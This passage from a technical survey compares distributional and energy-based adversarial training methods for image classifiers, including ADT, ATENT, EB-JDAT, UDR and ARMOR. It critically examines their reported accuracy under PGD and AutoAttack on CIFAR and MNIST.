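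| PGD, stopped early | not given | 56.80% | not given |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 62.67% |
| MART | 84.17% | 57.39% | 54.53% |
| ATENT | 85.67% | 57.23% | 62.34% |

ATENT beat early-stopped PGD training by 0.4 points and TRADES by 0.6, and scored just below MART. Jagatap and colleagues reported the best robust accuracy across stopping points, apparently measured on the test images, and this selection could easily produce gaps of this size. Their Carlini–Wagner attack was probably poorly tuned, because TRADES and ATENT kept five or six points more accuracy against it than against PGD, while in ADT's tests the two attacks did about equal damage.

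They also used ATENT to attack their own network. It was about as strong as PGD at ε = 2/255, but weaker at 8/255, where the network kept 59.7% accuracy compared with 57.2% under PGD, and at 12/255, where it kept 47.5% compared with 39.4%.

A later method, DALE, also samples perturbations with Langevin steps but projects them back into the ball. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) introduced it, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same approach as a way to limit the loss of clean accuracy. DALE's perturbations varied much less than PGD's along their second principal direction, which the 2021 paper interprets as a sign that DALE's are stronger. Dong and colleagues had counted greater spread as an advantage of ADT, whose samples were 1.95 apart on average in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random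 restarts. Neither measurement on its own shows which perturbations make better training data.

### Whether the gains survive AutoAttack

AutoAttack has been available since March 2020, when *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) used it to retest published defences. Neither the ADT paper nor the ATENT paper reports an AutoAttack result, and there appears to be no later one for either method, so it is unknown whether their gains hold against AutoAttack.

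The evidence for ADT is better, because its combined test counts the most damaging of six attacks on each image. TRADES scored 52.64% on that test with WRN-34-10. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) trained TRADES on the same architecture and measured 51.75% under AutoAttack. The scores come from separate training runs, but their closeness suggests that the combined test was reasonably strong. ADT probably improves on the methods it builds on by about a point when the baseline is well tuned.

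ATENT's lead over TRADES is much less secure, because a lead of half a point under 20-step PGD is weak evidence of the ranking under a stronger attack. MART was 0.8 points ahead of TRADES under 20-step PGD in ATENT's table, but in the 2024 comparison its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.11%, 2.6 points below TRADES. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) likewise found that TRADES, unlike MART, consistently improved on PGD training.

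A different group, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024), later tested distributional training with AutoAttack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training*. Their method, UAD-AT, models the distribution in the network's internal features instead of in the pixels. For each image, it measures how the mean and spread of every feature channel vary over recent PGD steps and earlier epochs, then draws new adversarial features from that range. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, UAD-AT had 51.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.68% for PGD training and 48.88% for TRADES. It also had the highest clean accuracy, at 86.78%.

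UAD-AT also changes the reference image that the network's predictions should match and penalizes differences between input gradients, so the gain isn't due to the distribution alone. APT, an earlier and simpler distributional method in the same comparison, kept 50.06%, slightly less than the 50.29% kept by ARoW, which does not model a distribution.

All these differences are small compared with the field's overall progress. The entries ranked 11th to 14th on RobustBench reach about 66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same ε. Several use much larger networks, and one used 100 million additional synthetic training images.

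## Energy-based joint training on clean and adversarial data

In ADT and ATENT, a Gibbs distribution describes the altered copies of one image. A classifier also defines a Gibbs distribution over all possible images, which training can also shape. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) used this to introduce the joint energy-based model (JEM), a single network that both classifies images and models the distribution of images. EB-JDAT (2025) adds adversarial examples to JEM training.

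### The energy inside a classifier

Let $f_\theta(x)[y]$ be the logit of class $y$, the score that goes into the softmax. JEM defines one energy for an image with a label and another for the image alone:

$$E_\theta(x,y)=-f_\theta(x)[y],\qquad E_\theta(x)=-\log\sum_{y}e^{f_\theta(x)[y]}.$$

The density of an image is then $p_\theta(x)=e^{-E_\theta(x)}/Z_\theta$. The constant $Z_\theta$ is an integral over all possible images, which nobody can compute, so in practice the density is unnormalised and can only be used to compare images.

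If a classifier gives an image the logits (2, 1, 0), their exponentials add up to 11.11, so the energy is $-\ln 11.11=-2.41$ and the first class has probability $7.39/11.11=0.67$. Adding 3 to every logit for this image leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −5.41, which makes the image about 20 times as likely under the model. Such shifts don't affect the ordinary training loss, so an ordinary classifier's density is more or less arbitrary. JEM training uses this degree of freedom to fit the density of the data.

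*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out that cross-entropy is the difference between the two energies, $E_\theta(x,y)-E_\theta(x)$. In the example, it is $-2+2.41=0.41$ if the first class is correct. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by raising $E_\theta(x,y)$, lowering $E_\theta(x)$, or both. Suppose an attack changes the logits to (1, 4, 0). Then $E_\theta(x,y)$ rises from −2 to −1, and $E_\theta(x)$ falls from −2.41 to −4.07. The model now misclassifies the altered image and assigns it about five times the density of the original.

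Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* that untargeted attacks produce images of lower energy than the originals, while attacks aimed at a particular wrong class produce images of higher energy. So whether adversarial examples have high energy, as is commonly claimed, depends on which energy one means.

### Training the density

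JEM training maximises $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log p_\theta(x)$. The first term is minus the usual cross-entropy. The gradient of the other is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big]-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x).$$

Following the log-likelihood gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. If the model's distribution matches the data, the two effects cancel on average.

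Drawing those images takes Langevin steps like ATENT's, but these go down in energy and may end up anywhere in image space. Grathwohl and colleagues took 20 steps per update and kept 10,000 samples in a buffer so that later updates could continue from them. Their noise was about 140 times smaller than exact sampling requires at that step size, so the sampler was close to plain gradient descent. They accepted the resulting bias in exchange for faster training. Training was still unstable, and they regularly had to restart diverged runs.

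Some researchers hoped that modelling the density would make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, reported this for a model that ran a few sampling steps on each input before classifying it. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.6%. Grathwohl and colleagues noted that the attacker in that test had no gradients through the sampling steps, and they provided these gradients to the attacker when testing their own model, JEM. JEM was clearly more robust than an ordinary classifier, but less robust than adversarially trained models at many perturbation budgets. In a later test, its accuracy was 4.28% under AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255.

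The obvious remedy was to add adversarial examples to training. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, used them in the classification term. Zhu and colleagues had already gone further with JEAT, which maximises the joint density of the adversarial image and its label. Their attack works only by raising the energy $E(x,y)$. It reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual attack.

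### Energy gaps in trained networks

In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed EB-JDAT after comparing the energies $E(x,y)$ of clean, attacked and generated CIFAR-10 images. In adversarially trained networks, the energies of clean and attacked images overlapped almost completely, but those of generated images lay further away. In JEMs, the energies of clean and generated images overlapped more, and those of clean and attacked images overlapped less. The table gives the average energy difference between each image and its attacked version. SADA-JEM is an improved JEM.

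| Training | Mean energy gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| PGD | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that aligning the three energy distributions should give accuracy, robustness and good image generation together. The correlation is striking, but it is weak evidence for this conclusion. If the table uses $E(x,y)$, as the plots do, the gap is the amount by which the attack lowers the correct logit, so it should be small whenever attacks fail. The gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing the ordinary network's logits by ten would shrink its gap to 1.02, level with TRADES, without changing any predictions.

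### One training step of EB-JDAT

EB-JDAT models clean images $x$, adversarial images $\tilde x$ and labels jointly, with the factorisation

$$p_\theta(x,\tilde x,y)=p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x,x)\,p_\theta(\tilde x\mid x)\,p_\theta(x).$$

The middle factor is new. Jiang and colleagues replace its likelihood with a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(E_\theta(\tilde x\mid x)-E_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

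Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw images from the model with Langevin steps, and compute the JEM gradient, which lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the samples.
2. Perturb each real image slightly, then take gradient steps that raise $E(\tilde x,y)$, with no added noise. Five steps worked best.
3. Compute the gradient that shrinks the energy gap between $\tilde x$ and $x$.
4. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy on $\tilde x$.
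5. Add the three gradients and update θ.

The classifier takes only one image as input, so $E(\tilde x\mid x)$ is presumably just $E(\tilde x)$. Jiang and colleagues call the result a genuine conditional energy-based model, but maximum likelihood training would require samples from $p_\theta(\tilde x\mid x)$, and step 3 uses the clean images instead. The result looks more like a TRADES-style penalty, although TRADES compares the network's whole output on the clean and adversarial images, while EB-JDAT compares only their energies.

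The printed gradient formulas for steps 1 and 3 also have a sign problem. Both use the energy of the real images minus that of the other images, but training should raise the energy of generated samples and lower that of adversarial examples, so the signs should differ. If the released code follows the formulas, one of the two terms does the opposite of what the text describes.

The adversary is pointwise, as in ADT, and the energy belongs to single images, unlike DAA's.

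### Reported accuracy, image quality and cost

Jiang and colleagues built EB-JDAT on two more stable versions of JEM, JEM++ and SADA-JEM. Yang, Su and Ji (2022) introduced SADA-JEM in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*. It adds sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. The next table compares EB-JDAT with its strongest rival under AutoAttack on each dataset, considering only methods that use no extra data. The ImageNet subset has 100 classes, with images reduced to 64×64 pixels. WEAT is the energy-based training method of Mirza and colleagues.

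| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 55.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | EB-JDAT, JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | EB-JDAT, SADA-JEM | 90.39% | 66.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | DHAT-CFA | 61.54% | 30.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | EB-JDAT, JEM++ | 68.09% | 35.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | EB-JDAT, SADA-JEM | 68.35% | 35.63% |
| ImageNet subset | WEAT | 61.90% | 24.52% |
| ImageNet subset | EB-JDAT, JEM++ | 63.02% | 32.40% |

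The paper's introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10, but that is the accuracy under 20-step PGD.

Image quality was worse with EB-JDAT. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. On CIFAR-10, FID rose from 17.38 for SADA-JEM to 27.42 for its EB-JDAT version, and from 37.12 for JEM++ to 39.67 for its EB-JDAT version. Clean accuracy also fell, by 5.6 and 3.4 points respectively. Jiang and colleagues report no generation scores for the other datasets.

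EB-JDAT's most attractive feature is its short training time. The SADA-JEM version took about 67 hours on an RTX 3090 GPU and used no extra images. Jiang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training on the same architecture with a million images from a diffusion model takes about 1,438 hours. Training with those images reached 63.35% on CIFAR-10 and 35.65% on CIFAR-100, where it tied with EB-JDAT. Methods with synthetic data can score higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network of EB-JDAT's size in ninth place on RobustBench, above the entries at about 66%, and a much larger one, a WRN-94-16, in first.

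### How much the energy terms contribute

The ablation on CIFAR-10 with JEM++ switches off parts of the loss:

| Terms in the loss | Clean | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on $\tilde x$ | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Cross-entropy and energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| All three | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

With both energy terms off, the network's robust accuracy was 62.96%, 7.4 points higher than LAS-AWP's. The energy terms added 1.7 points, all from the gap term. The JEM term improved only clean accuracy and image quality. The gap term also made training more stable, since the run without it collapsed at epoch 41.

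So most of the lead comes from something else. Jiang and colleagues describe the first row as standard adversarial training, but standard PGD training doesn't normally reach 63% under AutoAttack on this architecture without extra data. Even when the energy terms have zero weight, step 2 of the algorithm still makes the adversarial examples by raising $E(\tilde x,y)$, so the attack may be part of the explanation. The JEM++ training settings may also contribute. Running ordinary PGD in the same code would separate the two effects.

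The evaluation may also have been too easy. The supplement to *Your Classifier Can Do More* breaks the JEM++ result down by attack. The network kept 64.46% and 65.29% accuracy under two automatic versions of PGD, 70.72% under Square, which uses only the network's outputs, and 90.52% under FAB. The FAB figure is slightly above the clean accuracy, so the attack found essentially no adversarial examples, although it had outperformed PGD on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network. The 64.61% reported for the whole ensemble is higher than the 64.46% for one of its members, so the two figures cannot come from the same run.

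*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes FAB and one of the PGD attacks in the standard AutoAttack ensemble as targeted, meaning that they try particular wrong classes. Jiang and colleagues list their attacks without saying whether they were targeted. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, most rival methods scored between two and eight points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, whereas the JEM++ version scored only 0.3 lower. Rerunning the test with the targeted attacks could well lower the JEM++ version's score by a few points.

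The paper also tests for gradient masking, where a network resists attacks only because its gradients mislead the attacker. Accuracy fell to 2.29% at ε = 32/255, and 50 attack steps did more damage than one, so the gradients are at least useful to an attacker. Attacks transferred from a PGD-trained network reduced accuracy to 39.06%, far below the 64.88% under direct PGD. That gap would suggest masking if both attacks used the same ε, but TRADES dropped to 22.57% in the same transfer test, so the transferred attacks probably had a larger budget.

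*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method that gives cleaner evidence about the density term. It starts from an adversarially trained classifier and continues training with an added energy loss, replacing Langevin sampling with PGD that starts from unrelated images and lowers their energy. On CIFAR-10, FID improved from 28.41 to 9.12, while accuracy under AutoAttack at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 went from 75.73% to 75.75%. On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy stayed at 39.96% and its clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Learning a better density did not meaningfully improve robustness in either case, which agrees with the JEM term's result in the ablation. The method has no counterpart to EB-JDAT's gap term, so the 1.7 points attributed to that term still lack an independent test.

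### Networks that settle to an equilibrium

"Energy-based" has another meaning in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024). There, the energy $\Phi$ is a function of the network's neuron activity, with the image held fixed, and does not measure how likely the image is. Connections run both forwards and backwards between layers, and the network updates its activity repeatedly until it settles into a steady state, which determines the predicted class.

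Equilibrium propagation trains such a network by letting it settle under slight pushes of strength β towards the correct answer and away from it. With $s^{\beta}$ and $s^{-\beta}$ for the two steady states, the weight update follows

$$\frac1{2\beta}\Big(\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\theta}(x,s^{\beta})-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\theta}(x,s^{-\beta})\Big).$$

Each layer needs only its own activity and that of its neighbours, which suits low-power hardware.

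Mansingh and colleagues hypothesised that the network would settle to the same answer for a slightly altered image, making it robust without adversarial training. Settling does not guarantee the same answer, since the steady state can change when the image changes. They note that researchers had similar hopes for deep equilibrium models, which also compute a fixed point, but these models turned out not to be robust on their own.

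Networks with four convolutional layers were tested against PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Square and AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, but the adversarially trained network was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 1.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | AutoAttack | Square | CIFAR-100 clean | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 5% | 13% | 67% | 7% | 12% |
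| Vision transformer | 85% | 7% | 15% | 59% | 7% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained | 74% | 36% | 55% | 56% | 26% | 38% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88% | 15% | 47% | 64% | 6% | 24% |

Mansingh and colleagues call the equilibrium network's robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, based on averages over all attacks and strengths (0.58 against 0.61 on CIFAR-10). Those averages include very weak attacks, for which high clean accuracy raises the score considerably. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the equilibrium network is far behind, and on CIFAR-100 it does no better than the ordinary network. The 15% figure is also doubtful, because the network's four AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are identical to its four results under $\ell_2$ PGD, which uses a different norm and different budgets. One set is probably a copying error.

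The paper adapted PGD to the architecture by computing exact gradients through the settling process, and varied how long the network settled before the attack. If settling hid the gradients, longer settling should have made PGD weaker, but PGD grew stronger and levelled off at about 70 steps. This is reasonable evidence against one kind of gradient masking. An adaptive attack could go further, for instance by searching for inputs that tip the network into a different steady state, but nobody appears to have published such a test since.

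## One Wasserstein objective for PGD training, TRADES and MART

The early distributional methods made only the plain classification loss robust, and by 2020 TRADES and MART had improved on that loss. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows that PGD training, TRADES and MART are special cases of one Wasserstein problem, then relaxes the problem to get a new version of each, called UDR (unified distributional robustness).

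### Keeping a copy of the original image

In the usual distributional problem, the loss depends only on the moved image, but the TRADES loss needs the original as well. Bui and colleagues solve this by entering every image twice. A data point becomes $(x,x,y)$, and the adversary turns it into $(x',x'',y')$ at the cost

$$\|x-x'\|+\infty\cdot\|x-x''\|+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

Only the first copy can move at a finite cost, so $x''$ stays equal to $x$ and the loss can use both images. The three methods differ only in this loss, $g_\theta(x',x,y)$:

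| Method | Term for the original image | Term for the moved image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | cross-entropy on $x$ | $\beta$ × cross-entropy on $x'$ |
| TRADES | cross-entropy on $x$ | $\beta\,D(x',x)$ |
| MART | boosted cross-entropy on $x$ | $\beta\,(1-p_y(x))\,D(x',x)$ |

Here $D(x',x)$ is the KL divergence between the network's output probabilities on the two images, and $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

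Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, where they point out that adversarial examples are only defined for images that the network already classifies correctly. MART therefore weights its stability term by $1-p_y(x)$, which gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. An image with $p_y=0.2$ has a weight of 0.8, eight times that of an image with $p_y=0.9$. The boosted cross-entropy adds $-\log(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x))$ to the usual loss. This term penalises a high probability on any single wrong label.

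The unified problem does not match the original methods exactly. The PGD row includes a clean-image term that Madry and colleagues' objective lacks. The original MART finds adversarial examples by raising the cross-entropy, but the adversary in the unified problem raises the same loss that training lowers.

### From a hard ball to a soft one

Duality gives the same form of objective for all three losses:

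$$\min_{\theta,\ \gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{g_\theta(x',x,y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The cost here is the distance itself, so ε limits the average distance moved. Bui and colleagues recover the ordinary methods by using a hard-ball cost, which equals the distance up to ε and is infinite beyond it. No permitted move then costs more than ε, so the average can't exceed ε. The limit on the average therefore has no effect, the best penalty γ tends to zero, and each image moves to the worst point in its ball.

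UDR replaces the infinite cost outside the ball with a steep one:

$$\hat c(x',x)=\begin{cases}\|x'-x\| & \text{if } \|x'-x\|<\varepsilon,\\[2pt] \varepsilon+\dfrac{\|x'-x\|-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The temperature τ sets the slope of the transport cost outside the ball, and as τ goes to zero, the ball becomes a hard constraint again. Movement inside the ball still has a transport cost.

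With ε = 2.5, the four images at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from an error share a total allowance of 10. Under the hard-ball cost, the adversary flips the two nearest for 3 units and can't use the remaining 7. Under the soft cost with τ = 0.5, flipping the image at distance 3 takes $2.5+0.5/0.5=3.5$ units, so the adversary can flip three images for 6.5 units. The fourth would take another 9.5, more than the 3.5 left. If τ is below 1/9, the third image takes more than the 7 units left after the first two, so the adversary can flip only two images.

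### The training loop

For each batch of $N$ images, training has three steps.

**Attack.** Start each image at a random point within ε of the original. Then repeat a push and a pull $k$ times:

$$u=x^j+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x g_\theta(x^j,x,y)\big),\qquad x^{j+1}=u-\eta\gamma\,\nabla_u\hat c(u,x).$$

Nothing projects the image back into the ball. After the last step, clip the pixels to the valid range and call the result $x^a$.

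**Penalty update.** Compare the average cost of the attacked batch with the budget:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta_\gamma\Big(\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat c(x_i^a,x_i)\Big).$$

If the average exceeds ε, the bracket is negative and γ rises, so the next attack pulls images back harder. If it is below ε, γ falls and the images can move further.

**Parameter step.** Hold the attacked images fixed and take a gradient step on θ to lower the average of $g_\theta(x_i^a,x_i,y_i)$.

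The attack takes separate steps for the loss and the cost because their gradients differ so much in size. On MNIST, the loss gradient stayed within ±0.0005 per pixel while the cost gradient reached ±0.3, so a single combined step would mostly move the image back toward its starting point.

Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty γ, so the budget is known only after training. Here, one chooses the budget and γ adjusts to it. In both methods, each image moves on its own under a common γ, so Bui and colleagues seem to overstate the difference when they argue that a fixed penalty uses only local information about each image while a learned one also uses global information. The learned γ does add feedback from the average movement, which keeps the adversary from growing weaker or stronger as the network changes.

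### How far the images actually moved

It is unclear how much the learned penalty limits the attack. Bui and colleagues report that γ drifts to zero whatever its starting value, because the average distance usually stays below ε. With γ = 0, nothing in the attack keeps an image close to the original. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of 2/255 from a start up to 8/255 away could move a pixel by 28/255. Yet when they measured this at the end of training, no pixel had moved by more than 1.1ε, or about 9/255. Either γ was still positive in that run or the code limits movement in some other way.

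On CIFAR-10, the algorithm's pull uses the gradient of a squared Euclidean distance, while its penalty update measures movement in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the two steps don't optimise quite the same objective.

Little budget seems to have been shifted between images on CIFAR-10. About 78% of pixels ended between ε and 1.1ε from their original values, so the adversary behaved much like a pointwise one with a slightly larger ball. But a larger ball alone doesn't explain the results. Averaged over six attack strengths, PGD training with a radius of 0.034 (the size UDR reached) gained 0.75 points over training at 0.031, while UDR gained 3.08. PGD training with a radius of 0.037 gained nothing.

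A synthetic test with two classes in three clusters on a plane shows budget sharing more clearly. Under UDR, points near the decision boundary moved beyond the training radius of 1, while distant points moved little. Under a PGD attack, the UDR network kept 82.6% accuracy and the PGD-trained network kept 74.5%. However, the test attack had a radius of 2, which favours UDR because its training adversary could move points farther than 1.

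### Gains under PGD and under AutoAttack

The main experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All attacks were $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Each entry gives the accuracy of the ordinary method, then that of its UDR version. These are the results under 200 steps of PGD on the full test sets:

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 |
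|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.0% → 94.3% | 46.0% → 48.9% | 41.7% → 45.1% |
| TRADES | 95.1% → 96.9% | 51.9% → 53.6% | 49.7% → 49.9% |
| MART | 94.7% → 96.0% | 53.3% → 54.1% | 49.8% → 52.0% |

Under AutoAttack, with the same budgets but only 1,000 test images, the results were:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.9% → 90.0% | 42.5% → 44.8% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 90.9% → 92.2% | 49.1% → 49.9% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
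| MART | 90.6% → 92.3% | 48.2% → 49.1% | 44.8% → 48.5% |

UDR improved every entry, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 80.8% to 84.4%. The consistency is encouraging, but many of the gains are small. Each CIFAR AutoAttack figure comes from 1,000 images, so its sampling error is about 1.6 points. Testing both networks on the same images would make the estimated difference between them more precise but would not remove the variation between training runs.

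The CIFAR-100 budget is also unusually small, less than a third of 8/255. When Bui and colleagues trained and tested at 8/255, UDR raised the accuracy of PGD training under PGD attacks from 22.8% to 26.5%, but it added only 0.5 points to TRADES and 0.3 to MART. They give no AutoAttack results for that setting.

The largest CIFAR-10 gain is over a weak baseline. PGD training had 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack here, but Dong, Qu and colleagues later measured 47.68% with a ResNet-18 at the same ε, which is higher than UDR-PGD's 44.8%. The accuracy here is probably lower partly because the loss has an extra clean-image term, which trades robustness for clean accuracy.

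Bui and colleagues dropped that term for PGD training in their experiments with the larger WRN-34-10, which they tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adding UDR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.12% to 52.98% for PGD training, from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES, and from 53.91% to 54.40% for AWP, a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. These gains, from about half a point to just under one point, are the most reliable results in the paper.

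The same networks gained more under a Euclidean Carlini–Wagner attack. Averaged over three settings, UDR added 5.3 points to PGD training, 1.9 to TRADES and 4.9 to AWP. This attack balances success against the size of the change and has no fixed radius, so these gains aren't comparable with gains in robust accuracy at a given ε.

The most striking results are on MNIST, under PGD attacks beyond the training budget of 0.3:

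| Training | ε = 0.35 | ε = 0.375 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.1% → 90.1% | 6.8% → 79.2% | 2.3% → 22.3% |
| TRADES | 34.4% → 95.8% | 5.8% → 95.1% | 0.6% → 94.5% |
| MART | 9.4% → 94.1% | 0.9% → 92.8% | 0.2% → 88.8% |

The UDR adversary probably moved images well beyond 0.3 during training. For MNIST, the pull uses the gradient of the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which acts on only one pixel at a time. The other pixels can drift by 0.4 over 40 steps of 0.01, and they may already start 0.3 away from their original values. A fair comparison would need baselines trained at a larger radius, which Bui and colleagues tried only on CIFAR-10. It would also need AutoAttack, since PGD often gets stuck on robust MNIST networks.

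They also tested the fixed-penalty method of Sinha and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18. At its most robust setting, it kept 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than UDR-PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%, compared with 86.4% for UDR-PGD.

### Letting the adversary reweight images

A Wasserstein adversary can move images but can't change how much each one counts. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, allow both. Their adversary first shifts weight between images, which turns the data distribution $P$ into some $\eta$, and then moves the images to reach $Q$. The combined distance is the cheapest total over all choices of the intermediate distribution:

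$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_\eta\big\{D(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\}.$$

$D$ is an information divergence such as KL, and $C$ is the transport cost. The budget ε limits their sum, so the adversary chooses how to divide it between reweighting images and moving them. Scaling $C$ sets how much of the budget moving an image uses relative to reweighting it. If moving uses far less, the adversary almost only moves images, and if it uses far more, the adversary almost only reweights them.

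In the four-image example, an adversary limited to transport must move the images an average distance of 3 to make every one an error. If it can also reweight the images, with a KL term of weight one, the smallest total of average distance and KL divergence that achieves this is $-\ln\big(\tfrac14(e^{-1}+e^{-2}+e^{-3}+e^{-6})\big)\approx1.97$. The adversary lowers the total by putting 66% of the weight on the image at distance 1 and less than half a percent on the one at distance 6.

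For KL, the training problem has a short dual form:

$$\min_{\theta,\ \gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)/\gamma}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi_\gamma$ is the robust surrogate, the largest loss minus γ times the transport cost. The average over images has become a soft maximum. Differentiating it gives image $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)/\gamma}$, so training concentrates on the images that remain most vulnerable. With another family, the α-divergences, images whose surrogate loss falls below a moving threshold get zero weight until their loss rises again. The extra computation is slight, since the dual adds at most two numbers to the parameters.

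Birrell and Ebrahimi call the method ARMOR and apply it to UDR-PGD, TRADES and MART, using a ResNet-18 and the same attack budgets as before. ARMOR-TRADES and ARMOR-MART keep the hard ball, so they differ from ordinary TRADES and MART only in the reweighting.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR-PGD | 48.4% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
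| ARMOR-UDR | 48.6% | 53.6% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 51.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| UDR-TRADES | 49.9% | 53.6% | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| ARMOR-TRADES | 51.8% | 53.8% | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| MART | 48.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 49.8% |
| UDR-MART | 49.1% | 54.1% | 48.5% | 52.0% |
| ARMOR-MART | 50.6% | 56.2% | 50.2% | 52.1% |

Under AutoAttack, reweighting raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points for TRADES and 2.4 for MART, and on CIFAR-100 by 3.2 points for TRADES and 5.4 for MART. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.0 point for TRADES and 2.6 for MART.

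Birrell and Ebrahimi took the TRADES and MART baselines from Bui and colleagues' published results instead of rerunning them, which is risky. In the same table, their rerun of UDR-PGD on CIFAR-10 with the original implementation reaches 48.4% under AutoAttack instead of the published 44.8%, and 81.7% clean accuracy instead of 86.4%. The 3.6-point difference under AutoAttack is larger than any of ARMOR's gains on CIFAR-10. An MNIST test gives better evidence for the reweighting, because robustness degraded significantly as they gradually reduced it, but MNIST is a much easier problem.

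### Guarantees for finite samples

All these methods train on a finite sample, and the robust loss on that sample may poorly predict the robust loss on new data. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that Wasserstein training still overfits because its ball does not account for statistical error, and they propose a different uncertainty set. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) keep the existing sets and bound this error.

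Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$ and changes at a limited rate as the image changes. Let $R$ be the lowest achievable robust loss on the true distribution and $R_n$ the lowest on $n$ independent training points. For transport without reweighting, they prove that

$$\Pr\big(R-R_n\ge 2D_n+t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2/B^2},$$

and the same bound holds for $R_n-R$. The term $D_n$ measures how rich the family of networks is, and under suitable conditions it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A companion theorem shows that the network found by training is also nearly optimal on the true distribution, up to a similar error and any failure of the optimiser.

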